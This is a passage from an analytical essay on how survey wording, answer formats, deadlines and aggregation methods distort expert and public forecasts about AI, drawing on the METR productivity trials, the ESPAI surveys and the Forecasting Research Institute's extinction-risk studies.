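The developers were slower with AI, but after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. They were wrong about the effect of AI even though they were not bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took.

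The measured figure comes from a regression that allows for some tasks being harder than others:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain. The fractional change in time due to AI is *e*^*β* − 1. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were slightly harder. Adjusting for this gives a slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small. The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings gave almost the same result for the tasks that had them.

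The developers may have judged how fast they worked by how much effort it took. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. One said that the work "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But another noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues list "trading speed for ease" as a possible explanation for which the evidence is unclear. There are no effort ratings to compare with the time estimates, so nobody can check whether the developers who found AI easiest also overestimated its speed the most.

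Another explanation is that the developers may have anchored on their forecast of a 24% time saving, since they later lowered it only to 20%. They also never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had little to correct their expectations. Felt ease can't explain why the outside experts were even further off, because they hadn't done the work. These experts may have reasoned sensibly from earlier experiments, most of which had found that AI saves time. One of these, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), estimated that AI shortened a complex task by about 21% for 96 Google engineers, though with a wide margin of error. Its engineers were assigned a task, whereas METR's developers were working on code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues found signs that the slowdown was greater on the tasks developers knew best.

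The trial therefore shows a large error in people's beliefs about AI, but does not show that substitution caused it. In a better test, developers would rate their effort and estimate their time after every task, while a computer recorded the actual time. The researchers could then compare tasks that took equally long. If developers thought the less tiring ones had been quicker, they were using effort to judge speed. To find out whether the link was causal, the researchers could randomly vary the effort, for example by making some developers retype suggested code and giving the others a pause of the same length.

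The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

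METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

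The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% by filling the gaps with assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high. The 2025 trial gives forecasters a strong reason to distrust what users say about their own speed, but the best alternative to asking users has become harder to carry out because so many of them are convinced that AI helps.

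### "Will it happen by this date?"

Many forecasting questions have a deadline, which should make a large difference to the answer. Kahneman predicted that most forecasters would neglect it. He expected them to do the easier task of weighing the arguments for and against the event, and to report the balance as a probability regardless of the deadline.

Barbara Mellers, a psychologist on the Good Judgment Project, tested this by asking forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. She randomly gave each forecaster a deadline of either three or six months, so none of them saw both.

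| | Within three months | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% |

The regular forecasters' two answers are very hard to reconcile. If the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months, it had a 60% chance of surviving them. The extra one percentage point for the next three months then implies that a regime that had survived so far had a chance of only 1/60, or less than 2%, of falling in that period. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the six-month answer should have been

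1 − (0.6)² = 64%

The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 1 − (0.85)² = 28%, which is close to their answer of 24%. The calculation assumes a constant risk. Forecasters may reasonably have expected the danger to fade, but it would have had to almost disappear after three months to justify an answer of 41%.

Assad's regime eventually fell, in December 2024, so "yes" was the right answer to "Will it fall?" but the wrong answer to both questions Mellers asked.

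This was an extreme case. In her other experiments, regular forecasters did respond to the deadline, though less than they should have. It is also unclear whether the superforecasters did better because of ability, practice or teamwork. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the Good Judgment Project picked its top performers each year and put them into elite teams.

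Of the five exchanges, this one has the best evidence. Kahneman named the easier question beforehand, the researchers assigned the deadlines at random, and the regular forecasters' answers barely changed with the deadline. However, nobody had a separate group rate the strength of the arguments, so we can only infer that forecasters were answering the easier question. They may instead have started near 50% because they had no idea, then adjusted slightly.

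It is harder to tell whether AI experts neglect deadlines. In ESPAI's fixed-years format, respondents give probabilities for three dates together, which reminds them that time matters. Their probabilities rise from one date to the next, but they might have ignored the date if they had seen only one. The median probabilities of extinction with and without a 100-year limit are similar, which is consistent with neglect but has other possible explanations.

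A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether experts neglect the deadline in a forecasting question. Researchers would ask AI experts for the probability that machines will reach a certain capability by a given date, which would be 2028 for some experts, 2032 for others, and 2040 for the rest. Another group would give a probability for each of the three dates. That group's answers would show how much the probability changes when experts are thinking about time, which is the benchmark for a sensitivity check. If the single-date answers were much closer together than the three-date group's, the experts who gave them would have been neglecting the deadline.

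### "What will AI do in the economy?"

AI companies publish test scores when they release a new model, and anyone can compare them with last year's. The model's effects on wages or output depend on many other things, including how reliable it is in daily use, what it costs to check its work, and how quickly firms reorganise. A forecaster may see a rising score and feel that she has predicted the economic effect.

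The names of the tests make this substitution easier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understands. He suggested renaming it "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that. Mitchell applies his criticism to tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. After machines beat the human scores on it, a headline said that Microsoft's model had outperformed people at understanding language. In her view, the test covered only a narrow part of that ability, and machines could often get answers right on such tests by exploiting statistical patterns, without having the skill.

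McDermott's suggestion would make a good experiment on forecasters. All would see the same sample questions and scores from a test, but half would see the test's real name and half would see a code. If the group shown the real name predicted larger effects on employment, they were relying on what the name implied.

Even an accurate score can leave out much of what an employer needs. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution to tasks like those in their trial. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work would pass an automatic check of its core function, but the people who run the project would send it back. Scores also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning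 the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

Some forecasters may instead confuse an early demonstration with widespread use. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people often switch between the time scales for developing and deploying a technology, and so get their dates badly wrong. He estimates that it takes ten to twenty years just to get from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration. This is his judgement from experience, and some recent AI products have spread much faster than older technologies did.

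None of this shows that forecasters substitute scores for economic effects. Economists often say when they are using test scores as a proxy, so the choice is deliberate and others can criticise it. To find out whether people also do it unknowingly, researchers could describe an imaginary AI system that drafts contracts and ask forecasters how many hours it will save law firms. They would randomly vary the system's score on a legal test (70% or 90%) and the time a lawyer needs to check each contract (five minutes or three hours). If a lawyer can write the contract in three hours, a system whose drafts take three hours to check may save no time, whatever its score. Forecasters who predicted large savings whenever the score was high, and ignored the checking time, would be substituting the score for the economic effect.

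## How the wording of a question moves experts' AI timelines

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) randomly assigned AI researchers to different questions and answer formats. Those asked when machines would be able to do every human task, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked about every human occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. Respondents also gave dates in one of two formats, and the estimated wait for HLMI was twice as long in one format as in the other.

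### Tasks or occupations

Everyone who answered about HLMI read its definition and then gave dates. People who answered about FAOL first said when machines would be able to take over four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last taken over, and finally said when machines would be able to take over all occupations. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

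The organisers have made this comparison in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, in which the organisers contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 answered. That survey found waits of 45 and 122 years, which the table converts into calendar years. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations. Removing people whom the organisers had invited by mistake left 1,580 responses.

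| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. In the 2023 round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years. The trend down each column is still informative, because the questions hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of them as identical to those in the two earlier rounds. But anyone who quotes a single date from one column may not realise how much it depends on the wording of the question.

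### Is the gap incoherent?

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in 2024, argues that the two questions should in principle get the same prediction. The argument goes like this:

1. Every occupation consists of tasks.
2. When HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. If machines can do every task in an occupation better and more cheaply, they can do the occupation better and more cheaply.
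4. So when HLMI arrives, machines can take over every occupation, which is the definition of FAOL.

If that is right, FAOL can't come after HLMI, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But among people who gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what the researchers think the decades between the two dates will look like. Together, the dates imply that machines will do AI research better and more cheaply than humans for two generations while remaining unable to do at least one human job.

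The respondents could be defended on the grounds that an occupation is more than a set of tasks. A head nurse gives injections and fills in charts, but she also notices when a patient has gone quiet and decides which problem to deal with first. Taken literally, "every task" includes noticing and deciding. But ESPAI also uses "task" for things like folding laundry, so a respondent might picture HLMI as a machine that can do a very long list of such things. The respondent could then give a much later date for automating the nurse's whole job without contradiction. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

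Being able to automate every task in a job also might not mean being able to automate the whole job. One machine might lift patients and another write the notes, each more cheaply than a nurse, but getting them to work together might cost more than employing the nurse. This could explain a gap of a few years, but it's hard to see how it explains one of seven decades, particularly since coordinating the machines is itself a task, and the definition of FAOL only requires that suitable machines *could be built*.

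The FAOL group, whose question didn't tell them to assume that science continues undisrupted, may also have been allowing for wars and collapses. We can work out how much disruption they would have had to expect. Suppose a disruption would rule out automation completely. The chance of FAOL within 20 years should then still be at least

(chance of no disruption) × (chance of HLMI if there is no disruption)

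Using the median answers, the chance of no disruption times 30% can be at most 2%, so the chance of no disruption is at most about 7%. The respondents would have to think that a major disruption to science within 20 years was more than 90% likely. The average answers (12% and 35%) lower this to about 65%. This calculation is rough because different people answered the two questions, but few AI researchers can have been that gloomy about the next two decades in 2023.

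Grace and colleagues suggest two more ways people may have understood the questions differently. Some may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Others may have estimated when machines *will* replace workers, though both questions told them to think about feasibility, not adoption.

The survey has some evidence against the idea that physical work explains the gap. When the FAOL group named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. In the 2016 round, respondents also gave dates for single occupations, and their answers are even harder to reconcile with either explanation. Those who had studied in North America expected HLMI, which covers every task, in 74 years, but the automation of AI research in about 124. For those who had studied in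 Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Yet AI researchers mostly work at computers, and AI companies would have strong reasons to adopt a machine that did the research better and more cheaply.

The remaining difference is what people were asked first. The FAOL group had just thought about surgeons, and then about the hardest job to automate, so they had specific obstacles in mind. The HLMI group was asked about "every task", which gave them nothing as specific to think about, and they may have answered an easier question, such as when AI will be roughly as clever as a person. This would be question substitution, and it would make the HLMI date too early. But the warm-up questions may also have anchored the FAOL group on a few difficult jobs and made its date too late.

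If people were substituting in this way, the word "every" should make little difference to their answers. A 2019 survey, reported by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), provides a partial check. It asked machine-learning researchers about a lower bar: machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. They gave an even chance of this by 2060, almost exactly the date the 2016 group had given for *all* tasks. However, the survey also put the original definition to some of the 2016 respondents again, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. Within the 2019 survey, the stricter definition therefore did get the later date, but the two definitions were answered by different people, the group given the stricter one was small, and its move from 2062 was not statistically significant.

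The organisers could separate these explanations quite easily by giving half of the HLMI group the four jobs and the "last to go" question first, and telling half of the FAOL group to assume that science continues. If answering the job questions first moved the HLMI date decades later, we would know that most of the gap comes from what people had just been thinking about.

I think the argument for incoherence holds up well as a claim about the written definitions, because the legitimate differences between the two questions are too small to explain the gap between the answers. It doesn't show that any particular respondent was inconsistent, since someone who answered only one of the questions can't have contradicted herself.

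### Years or probabilities

The other experiment compares the fixed-years format with the fixed-probabilities format. Each person kept one format throughout. For HLMI, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and the fixed probabilities were 10%, 50% and 90%.

For a coherent person, the choice makes no difference. Take a researcher who thinks that HLMI has an even chance of arriving in the next 20 years and that, for as long as it hasn't arrived, the following 20 years always bring another even chance. Her probability that it arrives within *t* years is

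1 − 2^(−*t*/20)

She would answer 29%, 50% and 75% in the fixed-years format, and 3, 20 and 66 years in the fixed-probabilities format. All six answers lie on one curve, and either set of three would be enough to work out the other.

The real answers do not fit on one curve. These are the medians for HLMI from Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts:

| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
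|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10% within **5 years** | 50% within **20 years** | 90% within **50 years** |
| Fixed-years | **10%** within 10 years | **30%** within 20 years | **50%** within 40 years |

Suppose our researcher gives the median answers in both formats. In one, she says HLMI is 50% likely within 20 years. In the other, she says it is 30% likely within 20 years and 50% likely within 40.

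Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years format has given later dates since the survey began. In 2016 the organisers saw an effect of format in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies.

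The wording effect also appears in forecasts about ordinary jobs. In 2023, the median respondent asked for probabilities by fixed years gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. Asking how many years it will take until HLMI is 90% likely may imply that HLMI is coming and only the date is uncertain. Asking for the probability of HLMI within ten years makes it easy for doubters to answer with a small number or zero. Respondents may also take the years listed in the question as a hint about the range the organisers consider reasonable. Each of these effects would produce later dates in the fixed-years format, so the results can't show which of them are responsible.

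### Which format is better?

In both 2016 and 2023, Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance. Sophie Ma Zhu, David Budescu and colleagues compared the formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024) and found quantile questions more reliable. A quantile question fixes the probability and asks for the quantity, as ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format does.

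This is a reason to prefer fixed probabilities if the aim is to measure differences between forecasters. But a reliable format could still be inaccurate, for example if it made every expert's date fifteen years too early.

Researchers need outcomes to find out which format is more accurate for AI. ESPAI's respondents also forecast 39 narrower tasks in both formats, and many of those forecasts can be checked long before the ones about HLMI. For each task that machines clearly can or can't do by a given year, the organisers could score the probabilities that the two formats implied. If one format did better across many different kinds of task, it would deserve more weight, though the result might not extend to a question about all human work.

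The main change between rounds, a shift toward shorter timelines, holds despite the format effect. Even the format that produced longer timelines in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

### From answers to a headline date

The 2047 date came from fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves, not from any respondent's own answer. Adamczewski examined how much each step affected the result.

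A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. The fitting method often matched two of them closely and ignored the third. One person gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three answers. This corrected the individual forecasts but barely changed the group's date, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

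The method of combining the curves matters far more. Imagine five experts whose probabilities for FAOL are as follows:

| | Five experts' probabilities | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 0%, 5%, 10%, 80%, 95% | 38% | 10% |
| By 2080 | 5%, 60%, 90%, 100%, 100% | 71% | 90% |

Two enthusiasts pull the mean probability for 2050 well above the median, and one sceptic keeps the mean for 2080 below it. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined, with the median starting below the mean and later overtaking it. The median therefore makes the group look more certain than the mean does about when the event will happen.

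Another way to combine probabilities is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives more weight to extreme views. For two experts who say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only drops to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1%. This sensitivity is an improvement only if the expert can really tell 0.1% from 1%. The method also doesn't work on ESPAI's data, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole group's figure zero.

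Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, and has very low confidence that it's an improvement. He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His results, next to the original method's, were:

| | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

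His FAOL date of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116. The average doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority gave FAOL such low probabilities that it can't get there until their fitted curves rise. Those curves extend centuries beyond anything the organisers asked about, so 2843 doesn't reflect a considered view about the twenty-ninth century.

A single date also doesn't show how divided the respondents were. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' FAOL curves are close to zero and many others are close to 100%, so an average near the middle reflects almost none of their views.

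Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers usually see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI.

### Better questions and better reporting

Survey organisers can do something about all of this without waiting for anyone to discover the best wording.

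The simplest step is to have each person answer in both formats, in random order. The first answers could still be compared between groups, since nobody would have seen the other format yet. Comparing each person's two answers would also show how far individuals contradict themselves, which a comparison between groups can't show.

The organisers could then show people their conflicting answers. The researcher in the earlier example would see that she had given HLMI both a 50% and a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years, and could change either or both. The organisers should keep her original answers, because she may just split the difference to remove the conflict. She may also defend both numbers, as many people defended their answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle against plain arithmetic.

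The same approach would work for HLMI and FAOL, provided both questions carry the same assumptions about war and disruption. Anyone who puts FAOL later should be asked which occupation machines will still be unable to do in the year when they can do every task, and why. Someone who answers "nursing, because hospitals will be slow to change" was thinking about adoption, while someone who answers "nursing, because a nurse does more than a list of tasks" understood the words differently. Someone who can't think of an occupation has found a mistake in their own forecast and can correct it.

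Adamczewski would publish one pooled date for tasks and occupations, because readers who get two will pick the one they like, though he is only moderately confident in pooling. But if respondents took the questions to be about different events, the pooled date describes neither. Publishing the two dates side by side, with the pooled date as a supplement, would show readers the disagreement.

Organisers should include the exact wording of the question in whatever they publish. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for LEAP's scenario question only after criticism. Organisers should also say what scale people answered on, since switching between percentages and odds can change estimates of very small risks.

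Finally, they should report the spread of answers. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, the middle half of experts put the probability of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and by 2103 between 25% and 100%. A newspaper with room for one sentence about the 2023 round could write that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, but disagreed widely about both.

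## Very small probabilities and the scale on which they are given

The XPT's organisers also put some of its questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organisers then asked the same people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time they also showed them about ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

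| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage | "1 in X", with examples | The first answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A government that weighed costs against benefits would treat the first as an emergency and the second as roughly equivalent to one large plane crash.

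The organisers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from these figures which change mattered. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a way to separate the two effects. While answering, one group would see examples of rare events written as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning, and another would see examples of common events written as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give lower answers if the examples matter most, and the second should if the format does.

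In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that his team had surveyed the public again with the rarest examples removed. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list, so the examples influenced at least some of the answers. Karger was unsure how to interpret those people. They may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only have meant that the risk was very low, in which case their exact number adds almost no information.

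### Why the scale changes the answer

Copying the lowest example is an extreme case of anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their estimate towards it. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was plainly irrelevant to the question.

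A scale can have a similar effect without any examples. A request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that occurs to her. People know "1 in X" from lotteries, where X can be in the millions. On either scale, she may be answering an easier question, "how unlikely does this feel?", and then choosing a number that sounds small enough, much as the diner turned her enjoyment of a meal into 90%.

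Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls, a *New York Times* journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then gave a figure of about 15%.

The same probability can also seem more or less risky depending on how it is written. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "5 in 100". Someone expressing a given level of worry might therefore give a higher probability as a percentage than as odds. But this evidence is about how people read numbers, not how they produce them, and the size of the effect varies. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes weather experiments in which the choice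 between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. These differences in perceived risk are unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold gap on their own.

### What "50%" can mean

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer "50%" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Someone who has never thought about human extinction may say 50% without believing it is as likely as not.

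Paying forecasters for accuracy can also lead them to answer 50%, for a different reason. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while any other answer risks a worse score. Offerman and Palley show in *Lossed in translation* that people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains may report 50% for a whole range of moderate beliefs, and shift more extreme beliefs towards it. The Brier score encourages honest reporting only from people who care about their average score and not about the risk of a bad one.

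People may also start by giving each listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people's probabilities depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities, apparently for this reason. In a 1953 experiment, people who estimated how often each letter of the alphabet occurs overestimated the rare letters and underestimated the common ones. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came near 1/26, the share each letter would have if all were equally common.

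Someone who starts by dividing probability equally among the listed answers will start at 50% for a yes-or-no question about extinction. If the question instead lists five causes of extinction and "no extinction", they will start at about 17% for each answer, which puts the total for extinction at 83%. ESPAI asks researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. A researcher who starts from equal shares will have 20% on "extremely bad", and may stop adjusting before reaching the number they would defend.

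The list of possible answers matters too. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* compares two earlier surveys about human extinction. Spencer Greenberg's survey offered 18 answers, six of them below 1%. The lowest answer in Randle and Eckersley's survey was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". A respondent who picked at random would have chosen an answer below 1% a third of the time in Greenberg's survey and never in Randle and Eckersley's.

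Even careful people with no anchor tend to overestimate a tiny probability, because there is more room for error above it than below. If the right answer is 1 in a million, an answer can be too low by only 1 in a million but too high by almost 100 percentage points. This is one form of what *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an end-of-scale effect. Averaging usually removes noise, but near the end of the scale, noise pushes the average away from that end.

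### When a few answers make the average

Suppose 95 people say that the chance of extinction is 1 in a million and five say 50%. The mean is

(95 × 0.000001 + 5 × 0.5) / 100 ≈ 2.5%

but the median is 1 in a million. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 500,000. A newspaper could report any of these as the group's view.

Greenberg's 2017 surveys produced results close to this example. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that respondents' median estimates of the probability of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, while the means ranged from 11% to 18%. Between 11% and 18% of respondents gave a probability of at least 50%. If one person in eight does so, their answers alone raise the mean above 6%.

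The median can also be unstable. Greenberg got medians of both 1% and 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference, from samples of more than 200 people who were asked an identically worded question. This can happen when roughly half the group gives tiny probabilities and the other half gives 1% or more, because a few extra people on one side can move the median from one range to the other. Such chance variation might have contributed to the drop in the XPT organisers' survey, although their sample was larger and they asked the same people both times. The median can also differ widely from the most common answer. Rethink Priorities (2024) mentions an earlier American poll on extinction from AI by 2100 in which the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%.

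Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. He treats the geometric mean of odds as the natural default, and his best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%. In a forum discussion of the essay, Bates accepts that there is also a reasonable case for ordinary means. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1 in a million should say 5% if she has to give one number, because the 10% might be right.

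That defence works only if the people who gave high numbers believe them. Ignoring the five people in the example would be reckless if they have good reasons for 50%, but if they meant "no idea", the 2.5% is an artefact of the answer format. Survey organisers can find out by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or just don't know.

### Are experts affected too?

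The tournament's participants gave their forecasts as percentages. For extinction caused by AI, the public's 2% lay between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger says this should give people pause, because members of the public who gave similar percentages later gave vastly lower probabilities when they answered in odds.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, said the team was surprised by the size of the effect. The team expected a smaller effect in the tournament, the employee said, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed, but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000, their 3% would become about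 1 in 330,000.

Some evidence points each way. The superforecasters' medians were 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, so they were not confined to whole percentages. But even an expert's considered view may have formed in conversations about whether the risk is 5% or 20%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which the quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. These round numbers come easily to someone thinking in percentages, but a person who believed the risk was substantial would also write them.

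In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question with examples on experts or superforecasters. That experiment would be cheap to run and would reveal more about the 3% than another survey in percentages. The organisers should randomly assign the formats, since experts who remember their published percentage may convert it to "1 in X".

### Testing the scales on events with known frequencies

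Researchers can test which scale is more accurate by asking about rare events whose frequencies are known. In Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, for example, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably deadlier and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The real figure is around 1 in 50,000.

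The comparison helped her because she knew something about how the two dangers compare. An AI expert who hears the figure for lightning doesn't learn whether an AI system could escape human control. Karger also cautions that nobody knows whether examples improve accuracy on average, or whether thinking for longer beats a quick guess.

Pavel Atanasov is leading a larger experiment with the institute on low and medium probabilities. Karger reported that some ways of asking gave more accurate forecasts than others, but the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and he did not know whether the result would hold up.

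### Better scales and the errors they bring

Asking for odds lets people distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* favours frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, and readers can mistake 1 in 200 for a bigger risk than 1 in 50. The format is also awkward for people who think a catastrophe is likely, since someone who puts the chance at 70% would have to write "1 in 1.43".

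A logarithmic scale avoids that problem. It gives equal space to each tenfold step (1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on) and can be mirrored for probabilities close to 100%. Respondents can first choose a step and then narrow down their answer within it. The designer still has to choose where the scale ends, and this choice changes the answers of people who mark the middle because they have no idea. The middle is 1 in 1,000 if the scale runs from certainty to 1 in a million, and about 1 in 32,000 if it extends to 1 in a billion.

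The look of a scale can also affect experts' answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1 and seemed to space their marks for appearance. Asking for frequencies did not solve the problem, because the specialists found it very hard or impossible to imagine a hundred patients with a rare cancer and certain other characteristics. Forecasters would presumably find it no easier to imagine a hundred worlds with advanced AI.

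Comparisons with known risks make very small probabilities easier to understand, but they also anchor experts' answers to the examples. Organisers can limit this by choosing examples from across the whole scale and giving a different set to each randomly assigned half of the group. If the answers change with the examples, the organisers should publish both results, because the size of the difference indicates how unreliable the estimates are.

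Ranking risks before rating them is easier for respondents. A respondent first orders several risks from most to least likely and then gives each a probability. Jean-Marc Salotti estimated in 2022 that an asteroid has a 1 in 300 million chance of causing human extinction in the next century. A respondent who accepts this estimate and ranks AI above asteroids can't coherently give AI a lower probability. That minimum is very low, though, and a list full of rare natural disasters may lead her to place AI among them without considering whether it belongs there. A mistake in the ranking will also affect the probabilities she then gives.

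Organisers can also explain beforehand what the numbers mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences, defines 50% in its instructions as equally likely to happen or not. This should discourage people from answering 50% when they mean "no idea", although they can ignore the definition. Organisers could also convert each answer and ask for confirmation: "You said 2%. That is 1 in 50, or 6,000 times the chance of dying from lightning. Is that what you mean?" Some people would correct a slip, but others would take the question as a hint that their answer was too high. Organisers should therefore keep both answers and ask a comparable question of people who gave very low ones.

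### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

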